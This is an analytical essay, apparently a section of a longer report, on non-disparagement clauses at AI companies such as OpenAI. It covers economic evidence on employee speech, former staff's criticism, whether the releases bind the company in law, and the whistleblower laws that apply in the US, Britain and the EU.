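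Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied what workers then wrote on Glassdoor. Arnow-Richman and colleagues took their Glassdoor figures from this research. The three states had passed other workplace reforms at the same time, so comparing them only with the rest of the country could have been misleading, and the economists compared industries as well. About 70% of workers in professional and technical services had signed a secrecy agreement, compared with 41% in construction. If the laws made people freer to speak, ratings in the three states should have fallen further in professional services than in construction, with no such change in other states.

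The ratings followed that pattern. Across about 3.7 million reviews, the laws lowered the average rating by roughly 0.16 stars out of five, or about 5%, in an industry where 60% of workers had signed such agreements. Five-star reviews became 14.5% less common. People who left poor reviews became 23% less likely to hide their job titles, which suggests they were less afraid of their employers. Sexual harassment complaints to the EEOC rose by 26%, although the economists could not compare industries for that figure and the #MeToo movement had already made such complaints more common. Complaints about workplace safety seemed to rise too, but the estimate was imprecise and there may have been no change.

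For the release to separate careful companies from careless ones, bad employers must lose more from it than good ones. The evidence suggests they do, but it is a little shaky. *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (Upjohn Institute, 2026) reports that, in the published version of the study by Sockin and colleagues, ratings fell by about 6%, mainly at companies that already had low ratings. But the 2022 draft also found more negative reviews for companies with above-average ratings, so the result may depend on details of the analysis.

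### Whether the criticism cost employers money

A worse rating on a website does a company little harm unless someone acts on it. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) examines effects on investors, using data on 2,293 listed American companies from 2018 to 2021. After the same three laws, the business press published about one extra article a year on each company based in those states, compared with companies elsewhere. The average company appeared in about sixteen a year. The extra articles covered subjects such as lawsuits and crime rather than earnings, and they were more often negative. Journalists also cited employees more often, and share prices reacted more strongly to negative articles.

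The increase was only about one article a year, but the rise in non-financial news came entirely from companies that already got a lot of press attention. A leading AI company gets far more than most, so it could see a larger increase.

Recruitment seems less sensitive to criticism. Sockin and Sojourner's *What's the Inside Scoop* (2023) found that higher Glassdoor ratings brought more job applications only to smaller companies. Applicants presumably already know enough about a famous employer, or want its name on their CV regardless of its reviews. Investors in young companies may be more nervous. Chen, Ma and Zhang's *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (2026) found that startups received less venture capital after laws weakened their secrecy agreements. But the laws also made companies more worried about lawsuits, so investors may have been reacting to the risk of lawsuits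 rather than to anything employees had said.

The value of silence can also be estimated from what companies pay for it. California's STAND Act restricted secrecy in settlements of sexual harassment and assault claims from 2019. If employers had been paying a lot for secrecy, settlements should have shrunk once the Act took effect. A policy brief from the Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) at Stanford reports general agreement that settlements did not shrink, and no sign of the dramatic harms that critics had predicted. Employers may therefore not have been paying much extra for silence. However, a victim who can file a public lawsuit has plenty of bargaining power with or without the Act, so settlement sizes are only a rough measure of what silence is worth to employers.

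Research on retaliation gives the clearest evidence that employees' speech can cost companies money. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the income employees lose if they are fired for complaining. Employees then filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effects were strongest at companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls. An earlier draft, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that complaints would rise by 36.9% if whistleblowers had no risk of losing their jobs. These findings are close to what the first premise requires, since badly run companies lost more when complaining became less risky for their staff.

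### What carries over to AI companies

These effects probably run in the same direction at AI companies. When speaking becomes safer, people report more bad news, and some outsiders act on it.

The size of the effects under the state laws is a poor guide to the effect of OpenAI's release. The state laws let workers reveal facts about illegal conduct and banned retaliation, while OpenAI's release only freed employees to share opinions. A researcher who thinks five days of testing was too few therefore gets less from the release than a harassed worker got from California's law. The researcher's complaint is also probably about something legal, in which case no regulator would fine the company for it.

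Other differences make AI companies more vulnerable to criticism from staff. A Glassdoor rating averages many anonymous reviews, so one more review barely changes it. Critics from AI companies are few, often give their names and can reach an enormous audience. The studies also don't separate non-disparagement clauses from confidentiality agreements, so none of them shows what happens when a company drops only the non-disparagement clause.

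### What former OpenAI staff did with their freedom

William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, testified before a US Senate subcommittee that September. He said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have got past the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

The old clause would have forbidden him to say this to a newspaper, but it is less clear whether it would have stopped him from telling senators. The exit agreement let departing employees give information to government agencies, but OpenAI could have argued that this exception didn't cover voluntary testimony at a public hearing. Few people would want to risk millions of dollars by testifying under that uncertainty.

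The hearing led to no penalty for OpenAI. It added to the case for protecting AI whistleblowers, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to do so in May 2025, but campaigners were still asking Congress to act in August 2026. Such a law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so a company deciding whether to let its staff talk has less to fear from it than from losing customers to a rival.

The twelve former employees who tried to support Elon Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 threatened something more valuable to OpenAI, its plan to end its non-profit parent's control of the business. They argued that this would betray the company's mission. The old non-disparagement clause would almost certainly have forbidden anyone who had signed it from making that argument. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the twelve, had never signed, but those who had would have been risking their equity if OpenAI had not released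 them.

The judge did not accept the brief. On 5 May, however, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In April, former employees had signed an open letter asking those officials to block the plan. This is the best candidate for a case where free speech did OpenAI serious harm, because the company gave up a central part of a restructuring it had wanted for months. But the former staff were among many opponents of the plan. The attorneys general had legal power over the non-profit and were already examining the plan, so they might have insisted on the same change without hearing from any former employee.

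Other criticism has had less visible results. Steven Adler, who led product safety work at OpenAI, left in late 2024, after the company removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. In October 2025, as OpenAI prepared to allow erotic conversations on ChatGPT, he argued in the New York Times that the public should not simply trust the company's assurances about users' mental health. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned in February 2026, wrote in the same newspaper that OpenAI was repeating Facebook's mistakes by putting ads in ChatGPT.

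Both articles would clearly have breached the old clause. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements but postponed the erotic content, saying it needed to get better at estimating users' ages. Adler's article may have contributed to the delay, but so many other people had objected that it is impossible to tell how much.

### The speech of 2026

Others left in the same month as Hitzig. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week. At the end of February, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Google still accepted "any lawful government purpose" in its Pentagon deal two months later.

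A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition published in July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research, in which AI systems build better ones. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Tomek Korbak and colleagues later put the OpenAI total at 394.

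The petition in which hundreds of OpenAI employees publicly called for a way to slow the industry down is poor evidence that staff criticism harms a company. It blames competitive pressure, which affects every company and country, and criticises no employer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, and Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. The old clause would hardly have applied to such a statement, and it bound people who had left, whereas the signatories still worked there.

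Current employees had more effect when they opposed something their leaders wanted. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal messages. Employees also told Axios that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI said its policy follows what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies said executives were adapting to a public backlash, which would have pushed them in the same direction.

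These researchers owed little of their influence to the release, because the exit clause had never bound them. Fried and Mills attribute the researchers' leverage to scarcity, since companies have offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn also showed that its tolerance had limits.

The most widely read criticism of the year was aimed at Anthropic. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning over what he considered unsafe development. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million people. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying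 AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Several other colleagues backed him.

An exit clause like OpenAI's old one would have forbidden Coxon's criticism once he had left. It is unclear what he had signed with either company, or whether he lost his equity under a contract, chose to give it up, or left before earning it. If he surrendered shares to avoid a restriction on speech, Anthropic was doing something like what OpenAI did to Kokotajlo, but if he gave them up so that nobody could question his motives, Anthropic may have asked nothing of him.

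Anthropic says it closed its initial public offering on 20 November, so the warning did not stop the company from going public. The warning may still have lowered the price investors would pay.

### Why growth does not settle the matter

OpenAI has kept growing despite its critics, though this does not prove that criticism is harmless to an AI company. It had about 770 employees in November 2023 and roughly 4,000 two years later. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 200 million to 400 million between August 2024 and February 2025, while some of the company's best-known critics were speaking publicly.

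But growth shows only that other factors outweighed any harm from criticism. Suppose a company's sales would have tripled over two years, but criticism drives away a tenth of its customers. Its sales still rise to 2.7 times their old level. The loss equals 30% of its original sales, yet nobody would notice it from the company's accounts. Measuring it would require a similar company whose staff had stayed silent, and there are too few leading AI companies for a comparison like the ones economists made between states.

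Some of the most likely losses would not appear in sales. OpenAI's change of plan over its non-profit affected who controls the company, and Brockman's cancelled donation affected its political influence. Criticism may also do more harm later. A former researcher's statement that OpenAI rushed its tests may do little harm this year, but if the model later injures someone, the victim's lawyers will know whom to call as a witness. A non-disparagement clause can keep lawyers from finding out that a person has something to say, even though it usually can't stop that person from testifying under a court order.

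A small loss is also hard to interpret. In the cost model set out earlier, a careful company expects to lose little by freeing its staff to criticise it. A company unharmed by years of criticism might therefore be careful, or it might be careless but have customers who do not mind. Only the second possibility counts against the premise, and growth figures look the same in both cases.

OpenAI has kept growing, and has not come close to ruin, even though named former employees have accused it of weak security, dishonesty and putting products before safety. A careless company should probably still expect a real but moderate loss from such criticism, caused more by officials and its own staff than by customers. That would make its lawyers reluctant to offer a release unprompted, but the company may not refuse one once its researchers are angry.

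### The price of keeping a clause

Criticism harms a company, but keeping a non-disparagement clause that people know about also does considerable harm and little good. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, a study of how non-disclosure agreements affect recruitment, argues that job seekers can infer less about a workplace from a lack of bad news as these agreements become widespread. The same should happen at a single company once its clause becomes public. After May 2024, nobody could assume that OpenAI's former staff were silent because they were satisfied, and even sincere praise from them was suspect.

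Staff also come to resent the non-disparagement clause itself, as they did at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and enforcing it can make matters worse, as Meta found with the memoir *Careless People*. For a company that depends on a few hundred people whom its competitors want to hire, this resentment may well cost more than anything former staff would say. If so, releasing staff from the clause saves the company money, and even a careless company would be glad to do it.

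A company whose non-disparagement clause is still secret gives up an advantage by releasing its former employees, because their silence looks like contentment. It has no angry staff to calm, and it gets no public credit for the release unless it admits that it had been keeping them quiet.

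## Whether the release can be taken back

How easily a company can take back its release depends on what it did. It may have only stated that it does not intend to enforce the clause, given a written release to people who had already signed, or removed the clause from future contracts. A legislature can go further than any company by making the clause void. OpenAI's memo of May 2024 falls between a statement of intent and a written release, so people disagree about its legal force.

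### Did the memo bind OpenAI?

Within days, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the memo a large positive step but thought it had no legal force until OpenAI signed new agreements with its former staff. A contract normally needs consideration, and they had given OpenAI nothing in exchange for its new promise. He also doubted that whoever wrote the memo had the authority to give up the company's rights. Finally, he took OpenAI to be saying only that it did not "intend" to enforce the clauses, an intention which it could later change.

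CNBC, which saw the memo, reported firmer wording, saying OpenAI "will not" enforce the agreements. A company that honestly states an intention and later changes its mind has broken no promise, but "will not" is a promise, and courts sometimes enforce promises even when whoever made them got nothing in return.

The original clause may also have lacked consideration, since most leavers got only their already vested units for signing it. A court might decide that it had never bound them. A mutual clause is easier to defend because the company also promises not to disparage the leaver, which gives the leaver something new of value. OpenAI left mutual clauses out of its release, so it kept the clauses most likely to survive in court and gave up the more doubtful ones. That made the concession worth a little less, whatever OpenAI's reason.

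### Written releases in California

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and if California law governs the exit agreements, Mowshowitz's main objection conflicts with section 1541 of the state's Civil Code. Under that section, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a release extinguishes an obligation if the releasing party receives new consideration or if the release is in writing, "with or without new consideration". The code defines an obligation as a legal duty to do or not to do something, which would include a duty not to criticise. OpenAI's memo was in writing, so former staff would not have had to give anything in return, but they would still have to show that the memo was a release.

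California courts have been strict about that. In *Golden West Credit & Adjustment Co. v. Wilson* (Plummer, 1932), for example, two partners, Wilson and Karsch, owed a chemical company $1,996.23 for goods. When they dissolved the partnership, Karsch agreed to take on its debts. The company cancelled its contract with the partnership and signed a new one with Karsch alone, and some of its employees talked as if Wilson no longer owed anything. The trial court ruled that Wilson was free of the debt.

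The appeal court reversed that decision. None of the supplier's letters mentioned releasing Wilson, and section 1541 covers only express releases that the creditor intends to extinguish the obligation, not documents that might have that effect "in a round-about way". The employees' remarks did not release him either, because a job as a sales agent or credit manager does not by itself give someone authority to release people from debts to the company.

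Former OpenAI staff have a stronger case than Wilson had, because OpenAI wrote to them individually about the clause itself. The memo also stated company policy, rather than a salesman's guess about what head office might agree to. OpenAI told the press about the same policy, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated the pledge to US senators two months later. These statements largely resolve Mowshowitz's doubt about authority.

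His doubt about the wording is harder to dismiss. McGinity (2018), in *Release Agreement (CA)*, a guide for lawyers drafting business contracts, advises that a release given without new consideration must expressly show the intent to extinguish the obligation. A promise to discharge an obligation in the future is not yet a release. OpenAI told the press that it "will release" former employees, and reportedly wrote in the memo that it would not enforce the clause. Neither is as clear as "we release you from paragraph 14, as of today". A judge could treat the promise never to enforce the clause as a release, especially since OpenAI described it to the press as one, but a stricter judge could decide that the duty still exists and that OpenAI has only promised not to enforce it.

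Former staff could instead argue that the memo changed the contract, but that argument looks weaker. Section 1698, in Justia's *2007 California Civil Code Chapter 3. Modification And Cancellation* (2007), allows one written contract to change another, whereas the memo was a notice from one side and the recipients signed nothing.

### Waiver and reliance

Even if the memo was not a release, former staff would have two other defences. The first is waiver, which means knowingly and deliberately giving up a right. A waiver needs no consideration, but under the usual American rule a company can withdraw it for the future with reasonable notice, unless the former employee has already acted on it.

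The second defence is reliance, which lawyers call promissory estoppel. As McGinity explains, a promise can bind the person who made it if they should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcing the promise would avoid injustice. OpenAI's memo seems a good candidate because the company was writing to people who feared losing their equity if they spoke, and it should have expected some of them to speak after reading it.

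Suppose a safety researcher signed the old exit agreement in 2022, received the memo in 2024 and wrote in a newspaper in 2025 that OpenAI had rushed its tests. If OpenAI sued, a court would probably ask what the company had written, who had approved it, and whether the researcher published because of it. The researcher would have a good answer to each question and should probably win, whether or not the memo counts as a release.

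A second hypothetical researcher received the same memo but said nothing. In 2027, OpenAI's new leaders withdraw the promise in writing, and the researcher then decides to speak. Waiver would no longer help, and reliance would help only if the researcher had acted on the memo in some other way, such as by turning down a chance to sell shares. The case would depend on whether the memo had extinguished the non-disparagement duty in 2024. The law therefore protects people who have already criticised the company more reliably than those who are still deciding whether to.

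Even the first researcher would still face some uncertainty. Another state's law, perhaps Delaware's, might govern the holding company's power over the units. The exit agreement also protected OpenAI's officers, directors and equity holders from disparagement, and one of them might claim a right to enforce it personally. That risk seems small, but a nervous person with several million dollars in equity might still want a lawyer's opinion before publishing.

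### An assurance in London

Mowshowitz's objection would be stronger against Google. One of its executives told staff in Britain that the company would not enforce its lifetime clause against people who criticise it after leaving, but English law has no equivalent of section 1541. To give up a contractual right permanently, a company normally has to get something in return or sign a deed, a formal document that is binding even if the company gets nothing.

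Without either, a former DeepMind researcher sued by Google would have to rely on the English version of promissory estoppel. A court can stop a company from going back on a clear assurance if someone has relied on it and reversing it would be unfair. But the company can usually withdraw the assurance for the future by giving reasonable notice, so Google's staff have good legal reason to ask it to delete the clause from their contracts, whether or not they trust the executive who made the promise.

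### How likely a reversal is

Even if a company has the legal power to withdraw a promise, the consequences may deter it. OpenAI would have to write to former staff to say that they could no longer criticise it, and any of them could forward the letter to a journalist. The resulting scandal might well be worse than that of May 2024, because the company would be breaking a public promise too. It would also rarely know in advance who was about to speak out.

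In the cost model set out earlier, r is the chance that a company withdraws the release in time to prevent damaging testimony. If the careless company has no other way to keep people quiet, it gains 30 by releasing its staff and expects to lose (1 − r) × 60, so it releases them only if r is at least 0.5. If a confidentiality agreement already hides 30% of the damaging matters, the expected loss falls to (1 − r) × 42, and r needs to be only about 0.29. An r of 0.5 seems much too high for people who hold individual memos. An r of 0.29 is more plausible if the company can frighten people one at a time, since a private letter from a lawyer attracts less attention than a general withdrawal.

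To remove the doubt, a company could have an authorised officer sign a letter to each person stating that the company permanently releases them from the clause, with a deed for staff in Britain. A careful company would lose only a few hours to legal work, while a careless one would also lose its chance to go back on the promise. An unambiguous release is therefore better evidence of good intentions than a vague one. Vague wording is weaker evidence of bad intentions, because a company writing in the middle of a scandal may simply have drafted its memo badly.

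### New contracts for later leavers

A company that removes the non-disparagement clause from its standard contracts keeps its rights under agreements already signed. It can put the clause back next year. People who have already left without agreeing to it will be unaffected, but new hires will have to accept it or turn down the job, and departing employees may find it in a severance offer. The company can also ask current staff to sign it in return for a bonus or a new grant of shares.

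OpenAI's non-disparagement clause appeared only in its exit agreement, while a separate document made employees' equity conditional on signing that agreement. A company that drops the clause but keeps such a condition can restore the clause just by changing its exit agreement template. Deleting the condition too would be a better safeguard, because the company would then have to offer departing employees something else for their silence.

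Reintroducing the clause could also silence the people with the most current knowledge. Someone who left OpenAI in early 2024 may know a good deal about how it tested GPT-4 but has no first-hand knowledge of its 2026 models. If the company restored the clause in 2027, the critics it had already released could still speak, but what they knew first-hand would be increasingly out of date. Departing employees who had seen the latest tests would have to choose between severance pay and the freedom to criticise the company.

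A public policy makes it harder to take back the release quietly. To bring back clauses that discourage safety warnings, Anthropic would have to break or rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy, and readers can compare the old and new versions. A company that has only changed its contract template has made no comparable public commitment.

### American law already in force

A company cannot bring back a non-disparagement clause that the law makes void. Several laws already limit these clauses, though most protect reports to officials rather than public remarks.

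The broadest federal rule is the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff waive their right to whistleblower awards, even though the agreements let them report to the SEC.

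OpenAI's whistleblowers relied on this rule in the complaint that became public in July 2024. They alleged that the company's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that its agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to waive whistleblower awards. The leaked exit papers, by contrast, did allow reports to government agencies, possibly because the complaint covered several kinds of agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint.

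If the company had told investors that it tested a model for four weeks, the rule would let the safety researcher tell the SEC that the tests took five days, whatever the exit agreement said. The rule would not protect the same remark to a newspaper. Anthropic's stock-market listing also brings it under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which forbids listed companies to punish employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, but only if they report it to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.

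Federal labour law can protect public criticism, but mostly criticism about pay and working conditions. A complaint that a company tested its product too briefly does not clearly qualify. The law also excludes supervisors and managers, who are often the people present when a company decides to launch. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that a hospital had broken the law merely by offering furloughed workers severance agreements with broad non-disparagement and confidentiality terms. That decision overturned two from 2020, and the Board's view tends to change with its membership.

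California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, comes closer to what a public critic needs. It forbids employers to use non-disparagement clauses, including those in separation agreements, to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and it does not limit the audience to officials. But the person must reasonably believe the conduct is unlawful, which until recently excluded most complaints about AI safety.

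### California's AI law

SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It bars the developers of those models from making or enforcing contracts that prevent certain staff from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter that Transparency International U.S. and other whistleblower groups sent to Congress, praises the law for protecting such warnings even when the company has broken no law.

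The protection is narrow in other ways. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues consider this threshold worse than the standard in the main federal bill. The law covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and its definition of a covered employee does not mention people who have left. Covered employees may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to supervise them or fix the problem. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted.

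SB 53 may still help indirectly, because it makes some kinds of careless testing illegal. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company's framework promised four weeks of testing for catastrophic risks and the company stopped after five days, it may well have broken the law. A covered employee could report that to the attorney general without showing that 50 people might die.

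A former employee might be able to say publicly that a company broke SB 53. The Silenced No More Act protects disclosures about unlawful acts, and breaking SB 53 is unlawful, but a company would surely argue that skipping a model test is not an act "in the workplace" as the legislature meant it. The law is too uncertain for anyone to risk their equity on it. A company can also avoid the problem by promising less in its framework.

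### British and European law

British law gives public speech more protection. The Employment Rights Act 1996, which prevents any contract from blocking a protected disclosure, also lets a worker go to the press under certain conditions. In most cases the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and either have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up. Going public must also be reasonable in the circumstances. The conditions are looser for an exceptionally serious failure.

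The Act protects disclosures of information, so a bare opinion may not qualify. A DeepMind researcher who wrote only that "testing was rushed" could have less protection than one who revealed the five-day figure and explained why it endangered people. A release from a non-disparagement clause, by contrast, permits only the opinion. A more recent British law, the Employment Rights Act 2025, adds limits on agreements that hide harassment or discrimination, but it does little for someone worried about a model.

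The EU's whistleblower directive protects current and former staff at offices in the European Union, and no contract can waive the rights it gives them. OpenAI's 2026 policy sets out the directive's conditions for public disclosure. Since August 2026, the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. A complaint that an AI company skipped a safety evaluation required by the Act would be much more likely to be protected than a complaint that its lawful testing was inadequate.

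### Proposals in Washington

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be the first federal whistleblower law for AI staff. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal because it would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. It would also stop companies from using clauses signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would also cover contractors. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and it is uncertain whether the final version will include the amendment.

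Both proposals concern warnings to the government or within the company, and neither would create a general right to criticise an AI company in public. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a further bill from October. It would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at a current or former workplace under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency. This could help if an AI company had misled its customers about safety.

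Three larger AI bills were also before Congress in December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. A regulator would give staff someone competent to warn, but they would not be free to speak to anyone else unless Congress added a term voiding their non-disparagement clauses.

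None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Whistleblower protection is not always a priority even for people who want strict regulation. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, and its allies listed it among measures that "deserve Congress's attention" but left it out of their minimum demands.

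Congress could also weaken the existing protection, though a statute is harder to reverse than a company's promise. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Six months earlier, Transparency International U.S. and its co-signatories, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, had warned against this, arguing that it would leave staff with the right to report violations of laws that no longer existed. The danger has receded somewhat, since none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

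The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six AI companies and President Trump signed in September 2026, does not address whether a company can take back a release. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the commitments at length, and none concerns whistleblowers, staff speech or non-disparagement clauses. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

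| Law or proposal | What a person may disclose | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Possible securities violations | The SEC | In force |
| Federal labour law | Mainly pay and working conditions | Can include the public | In force, but the Board's view of severance terms has shifted |
| Silenced No More Act | Unlawful acts in the workplace | Anyone | In force in California |
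| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the Act | Attorney general, federal authorities, some people in the company | In force in California, for certain staff |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Substantial and specific dangers, and breaches of law | Government and the company | Not law; similar amendment proposed for the defence bill |
| FTC whistleblower bill | Wrongdoing at companies under the FTC | Not settled until Congress acts | Not law |
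| Employment Rights Act 1996 | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers to health and safety, and similar matters | Employer and regulators; the public under conditions | In force in Britain |
| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of certain EU laws, now including the AI Act | Employer and authorities; the public under conditions | In force in the EU |

### What a company gives up when the law has already acted

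A company gives up nothing by promising not to enforce a void clause. If it tells staff that they may report securities fraud to the SEC, it is describing rights they already have. A careless company would have to allow the same reports, so the promise is poor evidence of the company's attitude to safety. The promise can still be useful, because many employees do not know the law and a clause can frighten people even if no court would uphold it.

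OpenAI's release went beyond the law, because American law leaves most public criticism unprotected. None of the American laws in the table clearly protects a researcher who tells a newspaper that a lawful test was too short. OpenAI gave up a power it might have used against such a researcher, at least where the original clause was valid. Google's assurance in Britain also goes beyond the law in one respect, since it covers complaints about military contracts. British law would protect those complaints only if they revealed something like a crime or a danger to someone's safety.

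Congress could stop companies from quietly restoring the clause for employees who leave later. Under the Speak Out Act of 2022, courts already may not enforce a non-disparagement or non-disclosure clause against people who speak about sexual harassment or assault, if they signed it before the dispute arose. A comparable law for AI risks would let the public learn more from what former staff chose to say. But the public would no longer learn anything from a company's decision to drop the clause, because careful and careless companies would both have to obey the law.

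## What still keeps staff quiet after the release

Even an irrevocable release removes only one restraint on speech. A former safety researcher who wants to say that testing was rushed must still honor a confidentiality agreement, and may own shares they can sell only with the company's help. A researcher who still works there can lose their job for speaking out. If these pressures keep enough damaging facts hidden, a careless company can safely give up its non-disparagement clause and gain credibility for doing so.

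### A conclusion without the evidence

Confidentiality agreements bind more people than any exit agreement does, because staff sign them when they join. They apply even to someone like Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign anything when he left.

Suppose a researcher tells a newspaper that testing was rushed, and the reporter asks how short it was. The researcher can say that they were on the team and thought the time inadequate, but cannot reveal the confidential detail that four planned weeks became five days. The company replies that its testing was thorough. It may also publish a flattering fact, such as the number of tests it ran, because it decides which of its confidential information becomes public. If most of those tests ran on an earlier version of the model, the researcher cannot say so.

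The researcher could instead point to published dates or go to a regulator. Former colleagues could also separately say the same thing, which would be harder to dismiss than one person's view. All of these options are slower and less certain than stating the number.

A conclusion can still have an effect without evidence. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). But Coxon's warning was about the whole industry's direction, and readers could weigh it against what they already knew about AI. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors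 (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). An accusation such as "testing was rushed" is about one event at one company, and outsiders can do little with it unless they know what happened.

In the model set out earlier, the careless company expects to lose 60 and gain 30 by releasing its staff. That assumes their testimony does its full damage. If an accusation without supporting facts does only 40% as much harm, the expected loss falls to 24, and the careless company releases its staff too. It would break even at 50%. Nobody has measured the real figure for an AI company, but a figure below 50% would not be surprising.

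### OpenAI's hold over share sales

In early 2024 OpenAI could make a critic's shares nearly useless for years without cancelling them. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) quotes exit papers in which OpenAI told leavers that if they did not sign, they would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". To sell, they also had to comply with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI".

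OpenAI had run three share sales since 2021. Former staff typically sold months after current staff, and in at least two of the sales they could sell at most $2 million each, while current staff could sell $10 million. OpenAI said it separated the groups to avoid delaying current employees, but that explains the lower limit less well than the later dates. People who had joined a competitor could not take part in the official sales and had to sell directly to OpenAI or to an investor it had approved. OpenAI had a better reason for this restriction, because the law required it to give every seller in a tender offer the same information, which had included unannounced deals with Microsoft.

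OpenAI had also reserved the right to buy back a former employee's units at any time, at "Fair Market Value". This alarmed former employees because they had told the tax authorities that each grant's fair market value was $0 when they received it. A $0 valuation may be normal for a new grant whose value lies in future growth, and OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell for nothing. Still, few people would want the value of their life savings to depend on a company's goodwill.

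One former employee's emails show that these powers still worried people after the release of May 2024. Late that month he asked OpenAI whether it would exclude anyone from a tender offer "under any circumstances", and wrote that he and others needed answers before they could feel safe from retaliation through their equity. He had received no reply when CNBC published its story on 11 June. OpenAI repeated to CNBC that it had offered all "eligible" people the same price, and added that what they had signed made no difference. However, offering everyone the same price does not mean letting everyone sell the same amount, and the statement did not define who was eligible.

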